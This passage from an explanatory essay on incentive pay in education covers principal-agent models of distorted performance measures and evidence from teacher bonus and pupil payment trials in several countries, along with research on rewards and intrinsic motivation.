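Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more tested and a little more untested teaching, respectively. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each kind becomes more tiring as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much more tiring each becomes when the teacher does more of the other. The variable r measures the teacher's dislike of risk, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the test. The formula applies as long as the teacher does some of both kinds of teaching.

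With B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ all equal to 1 and r equal to 0, the best bonus is 1, the full value of the tested work, if the two activities don't affect each other (C₁₂ is 0). If they compete, with C₁₂ at 0.5, the best bonus falls to 0.5, and it falls to 0 if the untested work is also worth twice as much as the tested work. If teaching pupils to read makes it easier to teach them to write, with C₁₂ at −0.5, the best bonus is 1.5, more than the tested work is worth by itself. The best bonus therefore depends heavily on whether basic and higher skills compete for a teacher's effort or support each other, which the model doesn't specify. Noise only makes the bonus smaller; with C₁₂ at 0.5 and rσ² at 1, it drops from 0.5 to about 0.29.

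Instead of weakening the bonus, a school can split the job, as Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest. One teacher gets strong incentives to teach the skills that tests measure well, and another teaches the rest for a salary. A school can also hire teachers who value what the tests miss. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, consider a company that can measure profits better than social impact. It may do best to appoint a manager who cares more about impact than its investors do, because it can then strongly reward profits without the manager neglecting impact. Similarly, a school can more safely pay a bonus for spelling scores if its teachers would never give up reading novels with a class.

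### A bonus on a distorted measure

A bonus can do harm even if the teacher's tasks don't compete. The economist George Baker developed a model of this, and *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) gives a simple version with two actions. Let a = (a₁, a₂) be how much of each the teacher does.

- The designer's objective, G, is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂.
- The proxy is g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. (The small g has nothing to do with G.)
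- The teacher's cost of effort is ½(a₁² + a₂²).
- The teacher receives a salary plus b times the proxy.

Both the value and the proxy also contain noise, but it averages zero and doesn't affect a teacher who is indifferent to risk. The teacher does more of each action until a little more would cost as much as it earns. For the first action that happens at a₁ = bg₁ and for the second at a₂ = bg₂, so a = bg. The value of the work minus its cost is then

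b(f·g) − ½b²(g·g),

which is highest when b = f·g ÷ g·g.

Suppose the first action is teaching and the second is coaching for the test, such as practising how to eliminate wrong answers. Teaching is worth 1 per unit and coaching is worth nothing, so f = (1, 0). Coaching raises scores twice as much as teaching, so g = (1, 2).

| Bonus rate b | Teaching | Coaching | Value to the school | Teacher's cost | Value minus cost |
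|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| None, school directs effort | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At the best bonus rate, 0.2, the school gains only 0.1, compared with 0.5 if it could direct the teacher's effort. Any rate above 0.4 is worse than no bonus. At a rate of 1, the teacher collects a bonus of 5 for effort that costs 2.5, and the school gets teaching worth 1. The school could cut the salary by 2.5 and leave the teacher no worse off than with no bonus, but it would still lose 1.5.

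Changing the bonus rate changes how much the teacher does but not the mix, which stays at two parts coaching to one part teaching. To change the mix, the school needs a different test. If coaching raised scores only half as much as teaching, so that g = (1, 0.5), the best rate would be 0.8 and the gain 0.4. Marking the original test out of twice as many points would not help, because the best rate would halve to 0.1 and the gain would stay at 0.1. With the best rate, the school gets a share (cos θ)² of what it could get by directing the teacher's effort itself, where θ is the angle between f and g. That share is 20 per cent for the original test and 80 per cent for the better one.

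Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, characterises a performance measure by its distortion and the risk it imposes on the agent. Gibbons explains why a close correlation with the designer's objective is a poor test of a measure. A firm's earnings and its share price may move together because the business cycle affects both, but a manager whose bonus depends on earnings may still neglect the long term. Similarly, test scores and real learning may be correlated across classes because both depend on pupils' homes, and we can't tell from that correlation what a teacher will do to raise the scores.

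In this version a small bonus beats none whenever f·g is above zero, because coaching doesn't make teaching more tiring. Gibbons notes that the cost formula rules out the competition between tasks that made a flat salary best in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. A real timetable has a fixed number of lessons, so a teacher who coaches more will probably teach less, and the best bonus may be lower than Baker's formula implies.

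After 25 years of work on incentives, Holmström came to think that strong financial incentives inside firms are usually best avoided. One example in his Nobel lecture was Wells Fargo, a bank where bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. Whether teachers respond to test-score pay in a similar way depends on how much they can gain by coaching and how much by teaching, and only trials can settle the question.

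### Gains on the rewarded exam, and nowhere else

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports a trial in Kenyan primary schools. Teachers could win prizes if their pupils did well in exams, and the formula penalised them for pupils who didn't sit the exams. Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes but not on others. The teachers came to school no more often than before and set no more homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions. Much as in the worked case above, most of the extra effort went into coaching.

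Some teachers go further and cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention one in South Carolina who in 1989 gave her geography classes the answers to statewide tests to improve her own rating. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for cheating in Chicago's public schools by searching for classes whose scores changed unexpectedly from one year to the next and whose answer sheets had suspicious patterns, such as the same string of answers from many pupils. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year, and that fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how often this happened.

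The Chicago teachers who cheated were mostly responding to sanctions on low-scoring schools and rules that held back pupils who failed, rather than to bonuses, so the study is evidence about high stakes in general more than about pay. In Baker's terms, changing an answer sheet adds no value but greatly raises the measured score, and only conscience and the fear of discovery deter a teacher from doing it. A bonus scheme therefore needs to protect the test itself, for instance by having outsiders run and mark it.

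### Gains beyond the rewarded test

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports much more encouraging results from a trial in government-run rural primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The trial paid teachers bonuses for improvement in pupils' average scores. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in the comparison schools. (A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores spread. A gain of 0.1 takes an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and 0.27 to about the 61st.) They also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers received no bonus.

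Coaching doesn't easily explain gains in subjects that carried no bonus. These gains fit the case in which the tasks support each other, since a child who reads better will learn more science. Teacher absence didn't fall in India or Kenya. The Indian teachers reported giving more extra classes, homework and practice tests, so they may have done some coaching, but pupils also improved on questions meant to check understanding. It is unclear why the results in the two countries differed so much. The Indian tests may have been harder to coach for, but the trials also differed in their prizes, schools and pupils.

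Teachers' incentives also depend on how a scheme turns scores into pay. If pay depends on how many pupils pass, a teacher gains most by working with those near the pass mark. If it depends on the class average, teachers with well-prepared pupils have an advantage. Pay-for-percentile, which the economists Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal proposed in 2012, avoids both problems. It compares each pupil at the end of the year only with pupils who began at the same level, and averages the resulting percentile ranks over the class. Every pupil's progress then counts, and a teacher can earn as much with a weak class as with a strong one.

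*Pay by Design* (Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of pay-for-percentile in 216 schools in western China. Teachers paid this way outperformed those whose pay depended on the class average or on its gain over the year, and pupils throughout the class benefited. The advantage may not hold everywhere. *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, 2023) found that in Tanzania, simple rewards for teachers whose pupils reached set levels of proficiency worked at least as well. Pay-for-percentile treats every pupil fairly, but it is of limited use if teachers can't tell from it what to do next.

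### A manager's judgement against test scores

Most employers let a manager decide who gets a raise instead of using a formula, which may reduce distortion but allows error and favouritism. Andrabi and Brown (2025), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity*, compared the two approaches in 234 private schools in one large system in Pakistan. They randomly assigned the schools to three pay schemes for 2018. In the control schools, every teacher got a 5 per cent raise. In the others, teachers got between 0 and 10 per cent depending on their rank within the school. Some of these schools ranked teachers by a manager's rating, on criteria the manager set at the start of the year, and the rest used pay-for-percentile. Both methods produced the same distribution of raises and cost the system the same, so the main difference between them was how teachers were ranked.

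Both methods raised scores by about 0.09 standard deviations on a test that the researchers ran and marked. The gains were about as large or larger on questions from international tests and from the previous year's syllabus, which teachers had little reason to prepare for. So even the teachers paid by scores had taught their pupils something.

Andrabi and Brown recorded 6,800 hours of lessons and found that under score-based pay, time spent on test preparation rose fivefold, from 0.14 minutes to about 0.7 minutes in every 20, which was still a small part of the lesson. These teachers also lectured, shouted and punished more. Teachers whose managers rated them showed none of these changes, and came to work on about six more days than the control group's 145.

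In a survey, pupils' love of learning was 0.09 standard deviations lower under score-based pay than in the control schools, and unchanged under manager ratings. The evidence for this drop is weak, with only borderline statistical significance. There is stronger evidence that more pupils disliked their school, or wanted to leave it, under score-based pay than under manager ratings. On the combined index of social and emotional outcomes, neither scheme differed reliably from the flat raise. Andrabi and Brown describe these results as the first evidence that score-based pay can harm non-academic outcomes, so the lack of such findings from earlier trials is only partly reassuring.

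The researchers then tried to estimate how much noise and distortion each contributed. Noise matters even to a teacher who doesn't mind risk. The number of large raises is fixed, so the more luck affects the ranking, the less an extra hour of work improves a teacher's chances of getting one. Teachers on score-based pay were more likely to think their raise was out of their control, and what they did in class predicted their raise less well.

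Managers rated teachers in every school, but the ratings affected pay in only some schools. Andrabi and Brown used this difference to isolate the effect of noise, since an inaccurate manager should do more damage where pay depends on the rating. From this extra damage, they estimated that one standard deviation more noise lowers test scores by about 0.17 standard deviations. They studied distortion in the same way, using managers' written criteria. Where managers put more weight on test targets and pay depended on the rating, test scores rose and social and emotional scores fell, although the estimate for social and emotional scores is very imprecise.

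The difference between the two schemes in test scores then breaks down as follows:

−0.006 = 0.024 from less noise − 0.030 from less focus on tests.

Manager ratings gave teachers a clearer incentive but aimed it less narrowly at tests, and the two effects on test scores almost exactly cancelled out. On social and emotional outcomes, pupils under manager ratings were 0.043 ahead. Less noise in the incentive accounts for 0.008 of that and less distortion toward tests for 0.011, leaving more than half unexplained.

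The close fit for test scores is probably partly luck. Teachers' opinions of their managers only weakly predicted how noisy they found their pay, so the estimate of noise's effect is unreliable. The same method implies that one standard deviation more noise would cut the working week by 13 hours, which is implausible for people who work about eight hours a day.

How well manager ratings work also depends on the manager. In the fifth of schools where teachers thought the manager least accurate, basing pay on ratings had no effect on test scores. Managers rated male teachers about 10 per cent higher than comparable women when the ratings affected pay, but not when they served only as feedback. The managers in this trial knew their staff unusually well, and observed classrooms about twice as often as American principals do. When Andrabi and Brown asked them to rate hypothetical teachers, they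 gave growth in test scores twice the weight of attendance or classroom discipline. So the trial shows that a well-informed manager can weigh scores against other things, but not that a school can ignore scores.

*Hierarchy and Performance Pay* (2026) reports a similar result outside schools, from a trial among farm advisers in Punjab, Pakistan. Bonuses tied to digital records of activity mainly produced repeat visits to the same farmers, which count as activity even if the farmers learned everything the first time. When supervisors awarded the bonuses, under light oversight, they scheduled more training sessions for farmers.

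### Paying for good teaching as well as results

Schools can also keep the formula and add other measures to it. *Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants* (Leaver, Ozier and colleagues, 2020) describes a scheme in Rwanda that combined a pay-for-percentile score with three measures of the teacher's own work: presence, lesson planning and observed teaching. The top 20 per cent of teachers in each district won a bonus of about 15 per cent of annual salary. In the comparison schools every teacher got a fifth of that amount, so the expected cost was the same.

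People often worry that performance pay attracts teachers who are in it for the money. Leaver and colleagues could test this because they randomised twice. They first advertised new posts with performance pay in some job markets and fixed pay in others. After the recruits had started, they reassigned all 164 schools at random to one contract or the other, with a signing bonus so that nobody lost out. Some teachers who had applied for fixed pay therefore worked under performance pay, and some who had applied for performance pay worked under fixed pay. By comparing teachers who had seen different advertisements but worked under the same contract, the researchers could separate the effect of performance pay on who applied from its effect on how hard they worked.

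Recruits who had answered the advertisements for performance pay gave less away in a game that measured generosity, but they were no less skilled and their pupils learned at least as much. Working under performance pay raised pupils' learning by 0.11 standard deviations on average over the two years and by 0.16 in the second. Including the effect of who applied, the second-year gain was 0.20. Recruits on performance pay were present 8 percentage points more often, from a base of nearly 90 per cent, and were no more likely to quit. Observers also rated their teaching slightly higher.

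Paying teachers to be present is useful because attendance is easy to verify and an absent teacher can't teach. But a measure of effort can be as flawed as a test score if teachers can meet it without helping pupils, as Rwanda's later experience shows.

The government already had performance contracts for civil servants, with bonuses of up to 5 per cent of salary, but in schools they had become a formality. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that helped to run the trial, reports in *How Rwanda Tied Teacher Pay to Student Learning* that head teachers gave nearly everyone top marks and the full bonus. They might judge a teacher by whether the classroom was clean and the desks were straight. Letting managers decide had helped in the Pakistani schools, but managers there had to rank their teachers and could give only a tenth of them the largest raise, whereas Rwandan head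 teachers could give everyone the full bonus.

From 2023 to 2025, IPA and its partners tested eight new contracts with the government. In the first year, teachers prepared lessons better, taught better and entered more pupil data, but pupils did not learn measurably more than before. Some contracts began to show learning gains in the second year. In the third year, the best of the six contracts tested rewarded both teachers and head teachers for what pupils learned, and it added the equivalent of 0.6 years of learning. That figure is probably a slight overestimate, because it is the highest of six results. Still, paying head teachers for learning makes sense, because it gives the person who rates the lesson plans a reason to care whether the lessons work.

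The government made this version national policy in the 2025–26 school year, covering 107,411 teachers. The contract scores them on presence, preparation, teaching, data entry and pupils' progress. A total below 70 earns no bonus, 70 to 79 earns 3 per cent of salary, and 80 or more earns 5 per cent. Gibbons points out that an agent who has safely passed such a step has no reason to do more. A Rwandan teacher on course for 85 gains nothing from further effort, and one on course for 50 may give up. Teachers like the clarity, however. An education official quoted by IPA said their first reaction was "finally we know exactly what we have to do." There is no estimate yet of how the national scheme affects learning.

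### Better work, or better teachers

A bonus can raise scores without changing how anyone works, if good teachers stay and weak ones leave. That seems to have happened in Dallas, where in 2015 the school district began paying teachers by evaluation instead of by experience and degrees. *The Effects of Comprehensive Educator Evaluation and Pay Reform on Achievement* (Hanushek, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes the system. Each teacher's rating combines pupils' achievement, a survey of pupils, and a supervisor's judgement from ten short visits and one long one. Results for the whole school also count, to encourage teamwork. Salaries follow a two-year average of the ratings and can't fall quickly.

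Dallas took precautions against the rating inflation that ruined Rwanda's old contracts. It fixed in advance how many teachers could be in each pay category, and it marked principals down in their own evaluations if their ratings of teachers didn't match how much pupils improved. Ratings still crept up, but they remained about as closely related to pupils' results as before.

Because the Dallas reform was not randomised, Hanushek, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared the district with a weighted mix of schools from other poor Texas districts, chosen to resemble it before the change. Mathematics scores rose substantially and kept rising, but there was no clear gain in reading. Earlier versions of the study had found one. In 2023 the team reported a highly significant reading gain about half the size of the one in mathematics, and Hanushek et al. (2025) put it at 0.06 standard deviations, against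 0.16 for mathematics. The reading result is unreliable because it shrank as the analysis improved, but the mathematics gain appeared in every version.

Changes in who was teaching accounted for about 15 per cent of the mathematics gain in the 2023 version, but for most of it in the 2026 version. In Rwanda, by contrast, most of the second-year gain came from how teachers worked. The Rwandan trial lasted only two years and found no effect on who left, whereas Dallas permanently changed its whole salary scale, which gives teachers far more reason to move.

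Dallas also paid its better teachers to move to its weakest schools. The American Economic Association's *Teacher pay and student achievement* (2026) reports that large stipends drew effective teachers there. Scores in those schools rose by 0.4 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.2 in reading in the first year, according to Rambler Newspapers' *Performance incentives, evaluation improved Dallas schools*. When schools improved enough to leave the programme in 2019, their scores fell.

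### Which features go with which results

Coaching appears most clearly where pay depended on scores alone, in Kenya and in the score-based half of the Pakistani trial. But score-based pay also produced real learning in Pakistan and India, so its effects depend on the test. The gains in both countries showed up on questions that teachers could not easily have drilled, and a test made of such questions brings g closer to f. No trial has yet compared an easily coached test with one that is hard to coach for while keeping everything else the same.

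Direct comparisons are more trustworthy because they hold the country and the schools constant. Pay-for-percentile beat simpler formulas in China but not in Tanzania. In Pakistan, paying teachers by a manager's rating did as much for learning as paying them by test scores and was easier on pupils, provided that teachers thought the manager accurate. In later trials in Rwanda, the strongest contract paid both teachers and head teachers for pupils' learning.

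Paying teachers for ratings of their lesson plans and classroom practice is harder to assess, because the schemes that did so nearly always paid for learning as well. The ratings probably discourage the crudest coaching, but the first year of Rwanda's new contracts suggests that relying on them is risky, since they improved a year or more before the pupils did.

The bonuses were also mostly modest: around 3 per cent of pay in India, raises of up to 10 per cent in Pakistan, and 15 per cent for a fifth of teachers in the original Rwandan trial. Under Baker's formula, bonuses should be small when the measure is distorted. A district that saw these gains and offered five times as much would move down the table of bonus rates above, where the gain disappears and then becomes a loss.

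## Pupils paid to read, attend and score well

Teachers' bonuses affect learning only through what teachers get their pupils to do. A school district can also pay the pupils directly. *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2011) describes trials of such payments covering 203 schools and about 27,000 pupils in three American cities. In each city, a lottery among schools that had volunteered determined which ones would offer money.

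In Dallas, second-graders (aged seven or eight) earned $2 for each book they read, provided they passed a short computer quiz on it. Reading is an input, something a pupil does in order to learn. New York and Chicago paid for outputs, the scores and grades that result from learning. In Chicago, a pupil who failed a course received no money for that five-week period until they made up the course, and every pupil had to wait until graduation for half of their earnings.

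| City and grade | What earned money | Average earned in the year | Effect on reading | Effect on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2nd | $2 a book, up to $80 a year | $14 | 0.012 | 0.079 |
| New York, 4th | Scores on ten tests, up to $25 each | $139 | −0.026 | 0.062 |
| New York, 7th | Scores on ten tests, up to $50 each | $232 | 0.004 | −0.031 |
| Chicago, 9th | Grades in five courses: $50 for an A, $35 for a B, $20 for a C | $696 | −0.006 | −0.010 |

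The effects are in standard deviations on separate tests that pupils were not paid for, and none differs reliably from zero. Paid pupils in Chicago got slightly better grades and passed about half a course more, but both results are borderline. In New York, payment did not raise scores even on the tests pupils were paid for. On the last paid mathematics test, seventh-graders in the paid schools scored 0.115 standard deviations lower than those in the comparison schools.

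Fryer designed the trials to detect effects of 0.15 or more and warns that they may have missed smaller gains. That warning applies more to Dallas, where the estimate is compatible with a reading gain of up to about 0.15, than to New York, where the estimates are compatible with a gain of at most about 0.04 in either grade. We can therefore be fairly sure that paying for test scores did little for reading in New York, but much less sure that paying pupils to read books did little in Dallas.

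### Inputs against outputs

The average effect in Dallas combines different results for two groups of pupils. The payments raised reading scores by 0.173 among pupils who took their tests in English. Scores were 0.118 lower among pupils in bilingual classes, who took their tests in Spanish, although that estimate could be due to chance. Pupils in the bilingual classes had responded more to the offer, reading about 15 books each compared with 10 in the regular classes. But 6 of the 15 were in English, and Fryer suspects that reading these took time away from the Spanish reading that the weakest pupils needed. If he is right, the payments got pupils to read more books, as intended, but harmed some of those who earned them.

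In an earlier working paper with the same title, Fryer (2010) concluded that paying for inputs raises achievement and paying for outputs does not. That paper treated the English and Spanish results in Dallas separately and included a fourth city, Washington, where middle-school pupils could earn up to $10 a day for attendance, good behaviour and other things such as homework or wearing a uniform (Institute of Education Sciences, 2010). The estimated effect on reading in Washington was 0.152 after adjusting for differences between the schools but −0.041 without the adjustment, and Fryer called this sensitivity troubling. The 2011 paper leaves Washington out and describes its comparison of inputs and outputs as speculative, since its evidence for inputs comes from only one group of pupils in one city.

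The idea still deserves attention because it contradicts the usual economic advice, which is that a district should pay for results and let each pupil choose between reading, practice problems and asking for help. Paying for books could push a pupil who needs practice problems into reading instead. But the advice fails if pupils don't know what would raise their scores.

Seven researchers followed 12 New York pupils and their families and watched ten classrooms to see how the scheme worked. The pupils loved it, and when one school asked them to propose a new school law, they voted almost unanimously for paid tests every day. After each test, the researchers asked the pupils how they could earn more next time, and every pupil found the question hard. They talked about reading the test questions more carefully or checking their answers, but none mentioned studying harder, doing homework, reading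 the textbook or asking a teacher for help.

Thirteen pupils in two Chicago focus groups gave similar answers. They had come to school more and handed in more homework at first, but stopped trying when their marks on quizzes and tests didn't improve. "Classes were still hard after I tried doing my homework," one said. When asked why they hadn't tried other things, such as staying after school for help, another replied, "I never thought about it." The payment had made high scores more attractive, but these pupils couldn't see how to get them.

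These interviews are the best evidence for this explanation, though they covered few pupils, and Fryer lists three other explanations that fit the results. Pupils may know that they should study but fail to do it for a reward that is weeks away. They may also need good teachers or involved parents before extra effort raises their scores. To check this, Fryer compared New York pupils whose teachers usually produced large gains with other pupils in the city. The payments seemed to do more for fourth-graders with better mathematics teachers, but the pattern reversed in seventh grade. Finally, test scores may depend so much on luck that effort seems pointless. But reading still raises scores on average, so a pupil who knew this would have some reason to read.

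Pupils also had less money at stake than the average earnings suggest. A New York fourth-grader who improved by a quarter of a standard deviation, a large gain, would have earned about $14 more over the year. Most of the $139 average was payment for scores that pupils would have got anyway. The small stake makes the lack of response in New York less surprising, but it does not explain why Dallas did better, since the same improvement there was also associated with about $14 in extra earnings.

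### Later trials in Washington and Houston

*Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education* (Fryer, Devi and Holden, 2016) reports two years of results from Washington. Paid pupils committed 28 per cent fewer behavioural offences and attended slightly more. Their scores rose by 0.15 standard deviations a year in reading and 0.14 in mathematics. The combined two-year gains fall just short of statistical significance when the analysis allows for similarities between pupils in the same school. The scheme also rewarded results on short tests during the year, so it did not pay only for inputs.

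In Houston, the researchers paid only for mastering mathematics objectives in a computer program. Fifth-graders got $2 for each objective, and their parents and teachers could earn money too. Pupils mastered far more objectives than the comparison group, by 1.09 standard deviations, but their mathematics scores on the state test rose by only 0.076 standard deviations. Their science and social studies scores fell, and their reading scores probably did too.

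The Houston average again combines two different groups. Pupils who were already good at mathematics improved by 0.18 on a combined measure of mathematics tests and did no worse in reading. The weakest pupils also mastered more objectives, but they gained nothing in mathematics and lost 0.11 across the other subjects. Holmstrom and Milgrom feared this kind of competition between tasks among teachers, and here it occurred among pupils. The result is also a reason to be cautious about relying on inputs, since the weaker pupils knew exactly what to do to earn the money and did it without benefiting.

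Paying for outputs has also worked in some places. A Kenyan scheme gave scholarships to girls who scored in the top 15 per cent of their district. Kremer, Miguel and Thornton found in 2009 that it raised girls' scores by 0.19 standard deviations and boys' scores by 0.08, although boys couldn't win a scholarship. Fryer and colleagues also cite a trial by Behrman and colleagues (2015) in which paying pupils for their end-of-year mathematics results produced large gains. Paying teachers and school administrators as well roughly doubled those gains. The choice between inputs and outputs therefore seems to matter less than whether pupils know how to turn effort into learning, and whether the paid activity is one they need.

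### How hard pupils try on the test

All these trials measure learning by test scores, but a score also depends on how hard the pupil tries on the day. To isolate that effort, Levitt, List and colleagues told pupils about a reward only moments before a test, when it was too late to study (*The Behavioralist Goes to School*, 2016). Over 5,700 pupils in and around Chicago took the tests, which were computer-based and had little effect on their prospects. Pupils earned the reward by beating their previous score.

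Offering pupils $20 for improving, paid as soon as the test ended, raised scores by about 0.07 standard deviations. When pupils had the $20 on their desks during the test and had to give it back if they didn't improve, the gain was about 0.12, though the difference could be due to chance. An offer of $10 had no overall effect. A trophy that cost about $3 raised scores more than the $10 offer did, at least among younger children.

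Levitt and colleagues equate the effect of the larger payments on test scores with about five months of learning, yet the pupils had learned nothing between the offer and the first question. They evidently knew how to score higher and needed a reason to do so. This weakens the inference from New York, where pupils' confusion about how to study may have been only part of the problem, but does not refute it, because concentrating for half an hour is much simpler than planning a month of study.

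The same $20 had no detectable effect if pupils had to wait a month for it. A steady discount rate would have to exceed 800 per cent a year to explain this, so pupils may instead have given special weight to getting money at once. The groups offered delayed rewards were small, but the overall difference between delayed and immediate rewards was clear. Impatience could therefore explain much of the failure in New York and Chicago. It fits Dallas less well, because the cheques there came only three times a year. However, a Dallas child who finished a book could take the quiz and learn the result at once.

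The rewards all had almost no effect in the last and largest round of the experiment, run in Chicago's public schools. This counts against the other results. Levitt and colleagues looked for mistakes in how they had run that round and found none. The pooled figures above include it, so they are probably a fairer guide than the larger effects in the first four rounds.

Differences in effort can also distort comparisons between countries. PISA is an international test of 15-year-olds that has little bearing on the pupils' futures. In 2012 Shanghai came first in mathematics and the United States 36th. For *Measuring Success in Education* (2017), Gneezy, List and colleagues gave 25 old PISA questions to 447 pupils in two American schools and 280 in three Shanghai schools. Just before the test, about half of the American pupils received $25 in one-dollar bills and learned that they would lose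 a dollar for every question they got wrong or left blank. Pupils in Shanghai got an equivalent sum in their own currency.

The money raised American scores by about 1.5 questions, or 0.2 standard deviations. Scores in Shanghai changed by about 0.2 questions, which could easily be chance. Without money, many American pupils left questions blank in the second half of the test. Paid pupils attempted about 10 percentage points more of the questions in that half and were more often right on the ones they attempted, so they were not merely guessing.

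Pupils with predicted scores near the American average gained the most from the offer of money. The weakest pupils also attempted more questions but got no more of them right. A low score can therefore come from low motivation or low ability, and offering money on the day of the test helps to distinguish the two, because only pupils who know the material can respond with better answers.

Gneezy and colleagues calculate that the United States would have ranked 19th instead of 36th if the whole country had responded to the real test as these pupils did. The calculation is based on two schools and assumes that every other country's score stays the same, although pupils elsewhere might also try harder for money. The gap with Shanghai would remain large. The Hechinger Report noted that unpaid pupils there got almost twice as many questions right as paid Americans, and Sally Sadoff, one of the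 researchers, told it that "we're by no means fully closing the gap". The published version of the study, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Success in Education*, covers four Shanghai schools and reaches the same conclusion.

The pupils in Shanghai may already have been trying as hard as they could, or money may have mattered less to them. Medvedev, Davenport and colleagues reported in 2024 that money has a greater advantage over psychological incentives in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies than elsewhere. If that is right, finding that payment made no difference in Shanghai is weaker evidence that pupils were already trying their hardest than the same finding would be in Chicago.

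### When pay changes what the pupil wants

So far we have treated the pupil's own reward, R, as fixed and the payment, Δ, as an addition to it. Psychologists have long doubted that R stays fixed when a payment is added. In 1973 Lepper, Greene and Nisbett published an experiment with 51 nursery-school children, aged three to five, who had already shown that they liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Each child drew for a few minutes in a separate room. One group had first seen a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon, and had agreed to draw to win it. A second group got the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and a third group got nothing.

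A week or two later, the teachers put the pens out during free play, with no certificates on offer, and observers recorded how the children spent their time. Children who had drawn for the certificate spent 8.6 per cent of the time drawing, compared with 16.7 per cent for those who had got nothing and 18.1 per cent for those who had got the certificate as a surprise. The surprise group had received the same certificate and kept drawing, so the harm must have come from the offer beforehand rather than from the prize. Lepper and colleagues suggested that a child who draws for a prize later concludes that the prize was the reason for drawing.

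By the 1990s there were about a hundred such experiments, and researchers disagreed about what they showed. Cameron and Pierce combined them in a 1994 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, and concluded that rewards do not in general reduce people's own motivation. They wrote that teachers had no reason to resist incentive systems. Deci, Koestner and Ryan rejected that conclusion in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), based on their own 1999 analysis of 128 experiments.

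A 1999 analysis by Deci and colleagues measured how long people carried on with a task once rewards had stopped. Rewards for taking part reduced this time by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36 and rewards for doing the task well by 0.28. Praise increased it by 0.33. Deci and colleagues explain these results by people's need to feel competent and in charge of their own actions. A reward offered in advance tends to feel like control, which lowers motivation. People can also take a reward as a sign that they have done well, which raises motivation, so rewards for doing a task well do less harm than rewards for taking part.

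The two teams had analysed many of the same experiments but made different choices. Deci and colleagues point out that Cameron and Pierce had mixed boring tasks with interesting ones, had counted some measurements taken while the reward was still on offer, and had discarded about 20 per cent of the results as outliers, compared with 4 per cent in Deci and colleagues' own analysis. Mixing the tasks matters most. A reward can't destroy an interest that was never there, so including boring tasks makes the average harm look smaller. Excluding them, as Deci and colleagues did, gives a better estimate for tasks that people enjoy, but gives little information about the many school tasks that pupils don't enjoy.

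In 2001, Cameron, Banko and Pierce analysed dull and interesting tasks separately and found that rewards increased the time people later chose to spend on the dull ones. For interesting tasks, they too found harm from rewards that people expected and that depended only loosely on how well they did. The remaining dispute is about rewards for doing an interesting task well, which Deci and colleagues think are harmful and Cameron's team does not. Paying pupils for high test scores also rewards doing a task well, but few pupils find tests interesting.

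Fryer used a standard questionnaire to ask pupils in all three cities how much they enjoyed their schoolwork, and found a difference of only −0.017 standard deviations between paid and unpaid pupils. Many pupils never returned the survey, especially in Chicago. Fryer also concedes that the payments may be a weak test because they changed so little else. But the laboratory effects came from small prizes and a few minutes of drawing, so if they carried over fully to a year of payments, even a poor survey should have shown some effect.

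### What a pupil can infer from an offer

In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole explained the harm without assuming that people dislike control. In their model, the teacher knows more about how unpleasant a task is than the pupil, who has only a rough idea, perhaps from glancing at the first pages of a book. A dull book is more likely to put the pupil off at first glance, so the teacher has more reason to offer money for it. A pupil who understands this will take the offer as a sign that the book is dull.

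In simplified form, let g be what the pupil gains from reading the book, and c the cost in effort and boredom, which the pupil has to estimate. The pupil reads if

g + Δ − (expected c, given that the offer is Δ) > 0.

Suppose g is 6, and the pupil thinks c is equally likely to be 3 or 7. Without an offer, the expected cost is 5, so reading is worth 6 − 5 = 1 and the pupil reads. If the pupil then learns that the teacher pays only for dull books, an offer of 0.5 raises the expected cost to 7. Reading is now worth 6 + 0.5 − 7 = −0.5, so the pupil refuses. The teacher has to offer more than 1 for reading that the pupil would have done for nothing.

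A teacher who foresees this will not offer too little, so in Bénabou and Tirole's model a larger bonus still brings more effort while it is being paid. The damage comes after the payments end, when the pupil still believes that such books cost 7 to read, values the next one at −1 and does not read it. In another version of the model, the teacher knows more than the pupil about the pupil's ability, so an offer of money suggests that the teacher doubts the pupil would succeed, or even try, without it.

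The drawing experiment fits this account, because a child can't take a surprise certificate as a reason to think that drawing is a chore. But it fits the explanations of Lepper's and Deci's teams equally well, so it doesn't show which is right. In most trials, a lottery determines who gets an offer, so the offer isn't evidence about the task, though pupils may not know that or think about it.

In each of these accounts, the pupil's own reward depends on the offer, so R + Δ becomes R(Δ) + Δ. If an offer of 2 lowers R by 0.5, it still has three-quarters of its intended effect. If it lowers R by 3, the pupil is less willing than before. R can also rise, for example if a child paid to read discovers a favourite author.

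### After the payments stop

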